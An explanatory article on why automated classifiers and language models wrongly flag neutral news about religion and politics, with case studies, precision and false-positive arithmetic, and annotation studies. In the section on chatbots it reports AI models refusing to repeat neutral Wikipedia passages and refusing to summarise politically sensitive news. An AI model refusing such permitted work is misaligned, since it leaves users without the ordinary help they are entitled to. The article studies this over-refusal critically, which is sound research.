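# False positives on neutral news about religion and politics: how automated classifiers over-flag factual reporting

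## What it means for a classifier to flag neutral news

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, such as "prejudiced" or "not prejudiced". Social media companies, advertisers, researchers and chatbot developers run classifiers on far more text than their staff could read, mostly to find writing that is hateful, hostile or slanted. Classifiers miss some of that writing and flag other writing that is none of these things. They sometimes flag factual news about religion and politics simply because of its subject.

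An Indian news article reported that eight people had drowned, most of them while bathing for Sarva Pitru Amavasya, a day on which Hindus perform rites for their ancestors. *Decoding News Bias* (Shah, Shah and Attar, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to check news articles for several kinds of bias. The model labelled this article religiously biased, which the paper defines as showing unfair favour or criticism towards a religion or its followers. The article shows neither. It mentions the ritual because the ritual explains why so many people were in the water. The researchers counted the label as an error when they reviewed a set of the model's labels.

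A classifier flags a text when it assigns the text to the unwanted category, whatever anyone then does with the text. Neutral reporting states facts, or attributes opinions to others, without itself favouring or attacking a group. A false positive is a flag on a text that does not belong to the unwanted category. The false positive on the drowning report appeared only in a research dataset, but the same label on a live system could have lost the publisher readers or money.

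### From text to score to flag

A conventional classifier is trained on thousands of texts that people have labeled as, say, hateful or acceptable. Training adjusts the program's internal weights so that its output matches those labels as often as possible. In the process, it learns the features of wording that tended to accompany each label. These can include the names of groups that people often insult. Given a new article, the program converts the words into numbers and combines them using the weights to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1.

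A classifier's score estimates how likely the text is to belong to a category, not how severe the text is. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a commercial moderation service, notes that "The robot punched me" might score higher for violence than "The robot slashed me up", although the slashing is worse.

A classifier flags an article when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. An article about a temple dispute that scores 0.62 for hatred would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Google leaves the choice to its customers and advises them to test it. A lower threshold catches more hateful text but also flags more harmless text, and there may be no setting that avoids both problems. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers on a representative sample of tweets from one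 day in September 2022. No threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that were not hateful.

A large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, can classify a text from a description. The user describes the unwanted category and asks whether the text belongs to it. GPT-4o mini had to answer 0 or 1 for each type of bias, so there was no score to adjust. Instead of a threshold, the wording of the instruction and the model's existing associations with the category determine how readily it flags a text. There is still a trade-off between catching unwanted texts and sparing harmless ones. GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025 that Tonneau and colleagues also tested, caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones.

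### What follows from a flag

The consequences depend on where the news meets the classifier, and there are four main places: social platforms, advertising, bias-checking tools and chatbots.

On social platforms, a flag usually passes through another layer of software before the platform acts on it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a separate enforcement system decides whether to delete it, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta sums up its options as "remove, reduce and inform", where informing includes adding a warning label. *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, by the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns that wrongly recorded violations can accumulate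 quickly enough to get an account disabled. According to the same paper, machines make most moderation decisions. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, York and McSherry (2026) call automation a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to more advanced systems, which cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta promises to switch only where the new system has beaten the old one in all its tests.

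A brand safety filter keeps advertisements off pages that it rates as harmful or unsuitable for the advertiser. When it flags a news article, the publisher loses advertising income, though readers may notice nothing.

Bias-checking tools show their results to the reader, so a false positive amounts to publicly calling the reporter unfair. The BiasScanner application, for example, uses a language model to pick out biased sentences in news articles and explain each choice.

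With chatbots, a flag usually leads to a refusal. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot models to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, chosen for their neutral tone. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. The problem can be worse for news summaries. *TIM* (2025), a study of automatic news timelines, tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but had to leave all four out of its comparison because many of them refused the task or triggered a safety filter in the provider's interface. The researchers attributed this to the political sensitivity of the news.

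### Hate, slant, toxicity and sensitive topics

Much of the confusion about wrong flags comes from mixing up different labels. For example, an article reporting that a town council refused a planning application for a mosque by seven votes to four is sensitive only in its topic. If the reporter writes that the council "finally stood up to" the applicants, the article is slanted. A comment under the article that calls the councillors idiots is toxic, and one that calls Muslims vermin is hateful.

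Hate, or prejudice, involves an attack on people for belonging to a group. Meta's current *Hateful Conduct* policy covers direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", on the basis of characteristics such as race, religious affiliation or sexual orientation. It therefore mostly excludes criticism of a doctrine or an immigration policy, and abuse of councillors for being councillors.

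Shah and colleagues define political bias as unreasonably favouring or criticising a party, an ideology or a government policy. A news writer can do that in polite language, through the choice of which facts to include and emphasise.

Perspective API is a free scoring service that publishers have used to sort reader comments. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the operators will shut the service down on December 31, 2026.

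A sensitive-topic label describes only what a text is about, so it can correctly apply to neutral reporting. Google's service returns sixteen scores for each text. "Toxic" and "Derogatory" concern how the text treats people, whereas "Religion & Belief" covers faith and places of worship, and "Politics" explicitly includes political news. The drowning report should score high on "Religion & Belief" and "Death, Harm & Tragedy", and close to zero on "Derogatory". But Google calls all sixteen "safety attributes", and a customer who blocks any text that scores high on any of them will block the drowning report even though every score is correct.

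### Three causes of a flag on neutral news

The classifier made no mistake in that last example. A flag on neutral news can come from a classifier that misreads the text, from a rule that is too broad, or from a word list.

GPT-4o mini mislabeled the drowning report. Its instructions described religious bias as "favoritism or criticism targeting a certain religion", and nothing in an account of a fatal bathing accident fits that description. Shah and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "religious ritual" triggered the label, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

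A classifier can flag neutral news by correctly applying an overly broad rule, as happened with Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed". The word is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents, in war or as victims of political violence, and some Muslims have it as a name. Meta presumed that calling anyone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed" was praise, and its usual exceptions for news reporting and neutral discussion did not apply to the word. The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an opinion from March 2024, records Meta's admission that it had been removing posts that used the word in news reporting. Meta thought it likely that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other single word or phrase on its platforms. A more accurate classifier would still have flagged these reports,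 so Meta had to change the rule. In July 2024 it agreed to drop the blanket ban, as Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’ after year-long review* (2024) reported.

A word list is cruder still, because it produces no score and only checks whether a word is present. After the earthquakes of February 2023 in Turkey, a former member of parliament for the ruling party confronted Istanbul's opposition mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in a damaged city and called him "İngiliz uşağı", a servant of the British. Three independent Turkish outlets posted video of the scene. Meta removed all three posts because the phrase was on its internal list of slurs. The Oversight Board's *Political dispute ahead of Turkish elections* (2023) found that the phrase is ordinary political abuse and doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic. Meta came to the same view once the Board took up the cases,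 and restored the posts. It also removed the phrase from the list, as Meta's *Videos Criticizing a Turkish Government Official’s Response to the Turkey Earthquake* confirms. The Board later overturned Meta's removal of a Facebook comment on Kenyan politics for containing the word "tugeges", which the Board also thought should not have counted as a slur.

The Turkish case is weak evidence about classifiers, because a classifier queued only one of the three posts for review. Users reported the other two, and human reviewers confirmed every removal several times. The case does show how an error in a list survives human review, because reviewers work from the same list. In the run-up to an election, an employee who ran one outlet's page could not post for 24 hours, and another outlet lost access to live video for three days.

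Publishers find it hard to tell the three causes apart. Meta, for example, told the Turkish outlets that they had broken its hate speech policy but did not mention slurs. But each cause needs a different fix. Better training can help a classifier that misreads text, while an overly broad rule needs rewriting and a word list needs entries removed.

### Use and mention

Even if "İngiliz uşağı" had been a slur, the outlets had only shown a politician calling someone by it. Philosophers of language distinguish between using words to say something and mentioning them, as when quoting someone or discussing the words themselves. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, name journalism among the kinds of writing that require mention. The distinction is difficult for a classifier because the offensive words are the same in both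 cases, and only the surrounding text, sometimes just "he said", differs.

Platform rules can also blur the distinction between reporting a slur and using one. Meta told the Oversight Board that restating someone else's slur did not qualify as awareness-raising unless the post added "specific additional context". The Turkish outlets' neutral captions would have failed that test. The Board objected that journalists often leave out any statement of purpose in order to be impartial, and that the slur was not the subject of the story. It asked Meta for a separate, public exception for reporting. Meta's current policy does mention people who share slurs to report on them, and allows this where the speaker's intention is clear. Where the intention is unclear, Meta may still remove the post, so a neutral caption faces about the same risk of removal as before.

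A post may be removed even if it states its intention. In January 2023 an Instagram user in Turkey posted part of an interview in which the musician Ye praised Hitler, along with footage of a reporter condemning the remarks. Instagram removed the post because it repeated the remarks, according to JTA's *Meta's Oversight Board urges improved distinction between hate speech and criticism* (2023).

Newer language models handle mentions of hateful language better than older classifiers did, but they still make mistakes. In the 2024 experiments of Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled about 9% of replies to hate speech as hateful, against more than 20% for some of the older tools. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models on a standard set of hateful and acceptable statements, and each model's average accuracy across the two groups was above 95%.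 Such an average can hide poor performance on one kind of statement, however, and Wang and Song point to earlier audits in which moderation systems systematically over-flagged counterspeech (replies that challenge hate). Counterspeech at least contains disapproval that can help a model classify it correctly, while a straight news report contains fewer such cues.

News about religion and politics runs into these problems more than most subjects because of what reporters have to include. They must name the groups involved, using words such as "Muslim" or "immigrant", which are known as identity terms. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) notes that classifiers often treat the bare mention of a protected group as a sign of a violation. Reporters also have to describe conflicts, sometimes in vocabulary that extremists share, such as "shaheed". Much political news consists of one side's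 accusations against the other, which an accurate account has to print.

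## How false positives are counted, topic by topic

GPT-4o mini's label on the drowning report proves that such errors happen, but one case can't show how often. To find out, researchers run a classifier on articles whose correct labels they already have and sort the results into four groups. The classifier either flags a prejudiced article (a true positive) or misses it (a false negative), and it either flags an acceptable article (a false positive) or leaves it alone (a true negative). The usual measures are ratios of these four counts:

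- False-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)
- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)
- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The false-positive rate is the share of all acceptable articles that a classifier wrongly flags, while precision is the share of flagged articles that deserve the flag. People easily confuse the two because wrong flags raise the false-positive rate and lower precision. A journalist who wants to know how likely a fair article is to be flagged needs the false-positive rate. Someone who reviews flagged articles all day cares more about precision.

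### An invented example

Suppose a news aggregator runs a prejudice classifier on 100,000 articles. All numbers in this example are invented. In each topic, 1% of articles are prejudiced and the classifier catches 90% of them, but its false-positive rate differs by topic.

| Topic | Articles | Prejudiced | Rightly flagged | Acceptable | False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
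| Religion | 5,000 | 50 | 45 | 4,950 | 10% | 495 | 8.3% |
| Politics | 25,000 | 250 | 225 | 24,750 | 4% | 990 | 18.5% |
| Other subjects | 70,000 | 700 | 630 | 69,300 | 1% | 693 | 47.6% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 99,000 | 2.2% | 2,178 | 29.2% |

The aggregator could accurately report a false-positive rate of 2.2%, even though its classifier flags 10% of acceptable articles on religion. The overall rate is an average of the topic rates, weighted by the number of acceptable articles in each topic. Religion accounts for 5% of acceptable articles, so it adds only half a percentage point to the overall rate. If the classifier flagged 20% of acceptable religion articles instead, the overall rate would rise only to 2.7%, but a site that publishes only religious news would have 20% of its acceptable articles flagged.

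Precision is also worst on religion, where 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. Recall and the share of prejudiced articles are the same in all three topics, so the differences in precision come entirely from the false-positive rates. Even on other subjects, where the classifier wrongly flags only one acceptable article in a hundred, slightly more than half the flags are wrong.

### Why a low base rate makes most flags wrong

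The reason is that there are so many more acceptable articles than prejudiced ones. With b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

Precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F)

Wrong flags outnumber right ones when F is greater than bR ÷ (1 − b). With a base rate of 1% and a recall of 90%, that happens when the false-positive rate is above about 0.9%. If 10% of the religion articles were prejudiced, the same classifier would produce 450 right flags and 450 wrong ones. If only 0.1% were, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

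*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against deception, has a similar table for 100,000 hypothetical interactions. The defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in a hundred is an attack, and 8.3% if one in a thousand is. These two figures match those above for other subjects and for religion, because cutting the base rate to a tenth lowers precision almost exactly as much as multiplying the false-positive rate by ten. Since the base rate is usually uncertain, the paper recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates.

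Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect on real financial data. Their detector treated sudden moves in the price of stock index futures as signs of a scheduled economic announcement, and they used official calendars to check whether there had been one. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, every detection was right. On the first Friday of each month, which usually brings US employment figures, 9% of detections were wrong. In a wider set of business days, about a tenth of which had an inflation release, 81.7% of detections were wrong. Pooling the three sets gave an error rate of 59%, which did not match the rate in any of them. Checking the detector on only the first two sets would have suggested a precision of 95.5% on the third, where it was actually 18.3%.

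A classifier's precision on a research dataset is likewise a poor guide to its precision on news, because such datasets often contain a far larger share of unwanted text than a normal day's articles. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) started from a collection of online comments of which 7.93% were toxic. Keeping only comments with at least ten annotators raised the toxic share to 38.52%. A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of about 85% on the selected comments and 44% on the full collection, compared with 8.3% on the invented religion articles. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on a representative day of tweets.

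### How authors mix the measures up

In June 2020 YouTube blocked a popular chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content and restored it within a day. It gave no specific reason, but the channel's owner, Antonio Radić, suspected that talk of "black against white" was to blame. For *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) ran two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. One, trained on tweets, flagged 1.25% of the comments, and the other, trained on posts from a white supremacist forum, flagged 0.43%. The researchers then read 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged and judged 82.4% not hateful, 11.9% hateful and 5.7% unclear.

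Of the flags Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh read, 82.4% were wrong. They call this a high "false positive rate", but statisticians call it the false discovery rate. The false-positive rate is usually the share of all harmless comments that are wrongly flagged, and the paper's other numbers allow a rough estimate of it. In separate samples of 100 flags per classifier, 87 of the tweet-trained classifier's flags were wrong and 82 of the other's. Since nearly all chess comments are harmless, that works out at about 1.1% and 0.35% of harmless comments.

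Reading 82.4% as a false-positive rate would suggest that the classifiers flagged four out of five harmless chess comments, when neither flagged much more than one in a hundred. Quoting only the 1.1% would be just as misleading, because most of the flags were wrong. Both classifiers predate today's language models, so these rates are out of date.

A classifier's total can be correct even when many of its labels are wrong. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, had a model called Zephyr label a set of tweets, 43.0% of which were hateful. Zephyr also labelled 43.0% of them hateful, but only because its two kinds of error cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, so nearly a third of the tweets it flagged were harmless.

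### Comparing one topic with another

The most direct way to compare two topics is to subtract one's false-positive rate from the other's at the threshold in use. In the invented example, the rate is 10% for religion and 1.8% for everything else, a gap of 8.2 percentage points.

A common variant, equalized odds, also takes recall into account. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared texts that mention religion with texts that don't, and reported the larger of two gaps, in false-positive rate and in recall. For BERT, an early language model they trained on news article comments, the figure was 0.18 for religion as a whole. It was 0.20 for comments that mention Muslims, 0.10 for Christians and 0.06 for Jews. A large value could come from the model wrongly flagging one group's comments more often or from it missing abuse more often for one group, so these figures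 don't measure false positives alone.

Baldini and colleagues also found that the gap depended partly on the random values from which training starts. When they retrained the model DeBERTa-large with different starting values, its religion gap on a second dataset ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless texts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. So a developer who looked only at accuracy could not tell whether a given version had a large or small religion gap.

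A gap also depends on the threshold, and a gap at 0.5 may disappear at 0.8. This is a problem for a service that returns scores and lets each customer pick a threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, therefore proposed measures that use only the order of the scores in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). They started from the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 1 means some threshold separates the two kinds of text perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

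The most useful version for neutral news has the clumsy name "background positive, subgroup negative" AUC. It sets acceptable texts on a topic against unwanted texts on other topics:

Cross-topic AUC = probability that an acceptable text on the topic scores lower than an unwanted text on another topic

If the cross-topic AUC is low, a threshold that catches hatred elsewhere will also flag much acceptable writing on the topic. The ordinary AUC within the topic can still be high. Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective API's toxicity model on simple constructed sentences. Among sentences containing the word "homosexual", its AUC was 0.98, so it separated toxic sentences from harmless ones very well. But its cross-topic AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. In the sixth version,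 which Jigsaw had trained to reduce this problem, the cross-topic AUC was 0.91.

A separate threshold for a topic might help when a classifier ranks texts well within that topic but poorly across topics, because its scores for the topic are too high. No threshold will fix poor ranking within the topic.

Ranking measures can miss inflated scores for a topic, because the scores can rise without changing the order of acceptable and unwanted texts. Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap to detect this. For acceptable texts, it is the probability that one on the topic scores higher than one from the rest of the data, minus one half. Zero means that neither tends to score higher, and 0.5 means that the topic's texts always do. For "lesbian", the sixth version had a cross-topic AUC of 0.98 and an average equality gap of 0.41. It rarely scored a harmless sentence with the word above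 a toxic one without it, but it scored harmless sentences with the word above other harmless sentences about 91% of the time. A cautious customer who set a very low threshold would wrongly flag sentences with "lesbian" well before the threshold was low enough to flag the others. Threshold-free measures don't show how many articles a customer's own threshold will flag, so a publisher still needs the false-positive rate.

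An earlier ranking measure, pinned AUC, mixed a topic's texts with an equal number from the whole dataset and calculated one AUC for the mixture. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues showed why this is unreliable. They randomly deleted half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" from a test set. The pinned AUC of the model's first version for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggested a fairer model even though the model had not changed. The measure works only if every topic has the same base rate, which is rare in real data. In Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million online comments, 8% were toxic overall, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality were.

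Topics also differ in what their acceptable texts contain. Wang and Song found that one of their four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When they compared only sentences that were identical except for the group's name, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 wrong flags on statements about Black people involved slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and the test set included such sentences for only some groups.

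The false positive rate could be higher for religion news than for sports news because religion reporters quote more abuse. Publishers face the full gap whatever its cause, but comparing sentences that are identical except for the group named shows how much of the gap comes from the name alone.

### How many articles a rate rests on

Any measured rate comes from a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of 400 neutral articles, the usual 95% interval is about 7% to 13%. Roughly speaking, true rates in that range are compatible with the result. For a measured rate p and n articles, the margin on either side is approximately:

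Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 400 articles that is 2.9 percentage points. The formula is too crude for small samples, and statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Five wrong flags among 50 neutral religion articles is also 10%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Two wrong flags among 50 neutral politics articles is 4%, with an interval of about 1% to 13%. These intervals overlap too much to show whether the classifier wrongly flags religion articles more often than politics articles. With 400 articles on each topic, the same two rates would give separate intervals of about 7% to 13% and 2% to 6%.

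In the invented example, a researcher who drew 1,000 articles at random would get only about 50 on religion. Researchers can avoid such small samples by drawing a set number of articles from each topic, then weighting the results to get an overall rate. Recall is much harder to measure than the false-positive rate, because the random sample would contain only about ten prejudiced articles in total, and probably one or none on religion.

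The same problem affects the 3.6-point excess that Wang and Song found on identical sentences. They had only 96 acceptable sentences for each group, and the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so the excess could be trivial or substantial. The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If 400 articles include many versions of the same agency story, they contain less information than 400 separate stories, and the formula gives an interval that is too narrow.

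### Who decides that an article is neutral

All these measures assume that somebody knows which articles are acceptable. Borkan and colleagues call the assumption significant and say it doesn't hold everywhere. In practice, annotators read each text, and researchers take the majority's answer as the correct label.

One of the more careful attempts for news is BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts), a collection of 3,700 sentences from American news articles on controversial topics. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2021) had five experts label each sentence as biased or not. The experts were master's students with at least six months' experience in media bias. The researchers trained them to take a politically neutral viewpoint but admit that they can't guarantee full neutrality. They discussed the labels weekly during each annotator's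 first three weeks and discarded all of one annotator's labels.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes as a measure of how far annotators or instruments agree:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what random labelling would produce. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8, and accept values down to 0.667 for tentative conclusions. BABE's alpha is 0.40, which means two of its experts disagree on roughly 30% of sentences. About half the sentences are biased, so two annotators who guessed would disagree on roughly half of them.

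That was still much better than earlier news datasets, several of which scored around zero on alpha or a similar measure. Crowd workers who labelled 1,700 of the same sentences reached only 0.21, against 0.39 for eight experts. The crowd also saw more bias: its majority label was "biased" for 60% of the sentences, while the experts' was "biased" for 44% and "unbiased" for 47%, with no majority on the rest. If the experts' labels were the standard, a detector that copied the crowd's labels exactly would therefore have a false-positive rate no lower than about 15%.

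Annotators agree no better on hostile comments. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) lists earlier studies with an alpha of 0.5 for toxic comments on Wikipedia's talk pages and 0.38 for hate speech, where the raters were researchers who already knew the definition. It also cites a study in which African American and LGBTQ raters found comments more toxic than other raters did.

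The effect of label errors on a measured rate depends on whether the classifier makes the same errors. Suppose annotators wrongly label 2% of the acceptable articles in the invented religion example, 99 articles, as prejudiced. If the classifier has flagged those same 99, perhaps because it reacts to the same words as the annotators, they now count as correct flags. The measured false-positive rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, and precision rises from 8.3% to 26.7%, though the classifier hasn't changed. If the classifier has flagged none of the 99, its false-positive rate hardly changes, but its measured recall falls from 90% to 30%. A high score may therefore mean only that a classifier makes the same errors as its annotators.

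Majority labels also hide how much annotators disagree about an individual label. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and so gets a perfect score in the usual test. They then compared its answers with each annotator's own opinion. They estimated how often annotators change their answer when asked the same question again, and removed that share of the disagreement so that slips weren't counted as opinions. On Jigsaw's toxicity data, the ideal classifier had a precision of 0.774 and a recall of 0.494. On the less controversial task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, its accuracy was 99.7%. A better model can't remove this limit, because it comes from disagreement among the annotators.

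More careful labelling would remove only some of the disagreement. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed cases where they had disagreed. Many of these disagreements were mistakes or compatible answers. Most of the others were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted the comment differently, and they generally accepted the other interpretation as valid.

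Some apparent errors are disputes about the definition of hate speech. Wang and Song found 26 statements that all four of their models got wrong. In 24 of them, the models had flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage", which the test set counts as acceptable because it attacks no protected group. Results also depend on the cut-off researchers choose. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming site Twitch, tested the site's AutoMod filter on sentences that annotators had scored for offensiveness. The filter's measured recall fell when the researchers lowered the score at which a sentence counted as hateful, because that added subtler cases.

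The hardest question in defining bias in news is whether an accurate article can be biased by what it leaves out. BABE's annotators judged word choice, while those of BASIL, another collection of American news articles, also marked facts that a reporter had selected to sway the reader. Detectors trained on BABE scored 15 to 21 points lower on BASIL in *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026), although the two collections also differ in topics and format. A politely worded sentence that mentions a suspect's religion for no good reason could be neutral under BABE's definition and biased under BASIL's, so flagging it would count as a false positive on BABE but a correct detection on BASIL.

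## Bias detectors tested on real news articles

The drowning report is one of six wrongly labelled articles that Shah and colleagues reproduced in January 2025. They collected 9,790 articles in six domains where they expected to find bias: Hollywood, fashion, finance, sports, politics and religion. Only 415 of the articles were about religion, compared with roughly 1,850 in each of the other domains. GPT-4o mini labelled every article for seven kinds of bias: political, gender, racial, religious and regional bias, bias for or against a person or organisation, and sensationalism.

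The researchers then read some of the articles alongside the labels. They thought the model did well on gender, race, organisations and sensationalism, where the wording tends to give the bias away. On religion, politics and region it had flagged articles that simply reported facts. These are the other five examples:

- A letter threatened to bomb railway stations and religious places in two Indian states. The article attributed the threat to the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, and GPT-4o mini found religious bias.
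- The office of a former Indian vice-president denied that he had discussed politics with the governor of Odisha, a state in eastern India. The model found political bias.
- Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, called for more women in politics. The model again found political bias.
- A party in Odisha accused the governor's residence of acting as a "war room" for an election in another state. The model found regional bias.
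- Officials of an American college sports league were preparing for a Texas university to leave. The model found regional bias here too.

As with the drowning report, Shah and colleagues attribute these labels to keywords. But neither of their example keywords, "religious ritual" and "political figures", appears in the passages they print, so the trigger may be an article's subject more than any particular word. The model may also have attributed a speaker's bias to the reporter, since three of the articles relay one side's statement. The instructions may have encouraged flags too, because they set a low bar: "language or content that may indicate bias". They also defined religious bias without the word "unfair", which is in the paper's own definition. Running the drowning report again without the festival's name, or with stricter instructions, would have helped separate these explanations.

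### What the labels cannot show

Shah and colleagues report neither a false-positive rate nor how many articles they read, so the six errors don't show how common such mistakes are. The closest figure is that GPT-4o mini flagged 4,886 of 9,790 articles, or half, for at least one kind of bias. The model may flag far too much, or half the articles may really have been slanted or sensational, since the researchers picked domains where they expected bias.

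They then discarded the 4,904 articles without any label and used the rest to train five smaller classifiers to reproduce GPT-4o mini's labels. This removed every article that GPT-4o mini considered free of bias from both the training and test data. A plain report on a temple festival, for example, would have been excluded if GPT-4o mini had correctly left it unlabeled. The remaining examples of "no religious bias" were all articles that the model had flagged for something else. The researchers also gave extra weight to the positive examples of each bias because these were usually the minority. This weighting tends to make a classifier flag more readily.

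The best of the five, a version of BERT, had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.96 on religious bias, measured against GPT-4o mini's own labels. If BERT flagged the drowning report, the test would count that as correct. A precision of 0.83 means that GPT-4o mini had also flagged 83% of the articles BERT flagged. The test did not measure how many of them a careful reader would call biased.

### Detectors trained on expert labels

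Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, compared a bias detector trained on people's labels with one trained on language models' labels. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on about 3,000 expert-labelled news sentences from BABE, and another on about 34,000 news sentences that three open language models had labelled by majority vote. They tested both copies on BABE sentences held back from training and on BASIL, whose 300 articles cover American political events. On BASIL they counted only slanted wording as bias.

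The paper reports precision and recall but no false-positive rates. It also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement between the detector and the labels. For a given precision and recall, this coefficient depends only on the base rate, so the three figures together reveal that about 56% of the BABE test sentences were biased and about 7% of the BASIL ones. With b for the base rate, R for recall and P for precision, the false-positive rate follows:

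False-positive rate = bR(1 − P) ÷ (P(1 − b))

| Labels used in training | Test set | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | BABE | 0.92 | 0.77 | about 9% |
| Experts' | BASIL | 0.17 | 0.38 | about 13% |
| Language models' | BABE | 0.88 | 0.81 | about 15% |
| Language models' | BASIL | 0.17 | 0.50 | about 17% |

On BABE, the detector trained on language models' labels caught slightly more biased sentences but wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable ones, compared with 9% for the detector trained on experts' labels. The classifiers that Shah and colleagues trained may have a similar weakness, though their training data and task differed.

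Five out of six flags on BASIL were wrong. Most of the drop in precision from BABE comes from BASIL's much smaller share of biased sentences, as the false-positive rates rose by only a few points. Even if the expert-trained detector had kept its BABE recall and false-positive rate, its precision on BASIL would have fallen from 0.92 to about 0.38. The share of biased sentences in ordinary news is closer to BASIL's than to BABE's. Horych and colleagues cite an earlier finding of about 10% in a sample of news articles.

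A modest error rate on sentences also adds up over a whole article. BASIL's articles average 26 sentences, so a detector that wrongly flags 9% of acceptable sentences will flag two or three in a neutral article of that length. If the errors were independent, fewer than one in ten such articles would have no flagged sentences. A reader who sees flagged sentences in nearly every story could easily conclude that nearly every story is slanted.

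Fahs and colleagues compared more models on the same two collections in 2026, using a measure called macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for biased and unbiased sentences. The best model, again a version of RoBERTa trained on BABE, scored 0.85 on BABE and 0.70 on BASIL. The largest model, DeBERTa-v3, had the biggest drop, from 0.75 to 0.54. Unlike the study by Horych and colleagues, this one also counted slanted selection of facts as bias on BASIL, which may explain part of the drop.

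A macro-F1 score does not determine the false-positive rate. On a set with equal numbers of biased and neutral sentences, a classifier that wrongly flags 5% of neutral sentences and misses 25% of biased ones scores about 0.85. A classifier that wrongly flags 25% and misses 5% gets the same score but would be much worse for publishers.

The lowest scores do offer some evidence about wrong flags. Fahs and colleagues also tested four "zero-shot" models, which had no training on examples of biased news. These models had learned to judge whether one statement follows from another, so the researchers had them judge whether "This example is biased" or "This example is not biased" followed better from each news sentence. On BASIL, DistilBERT and BART scored 0.32 and 0.24 and put nearly all sentences in one class.

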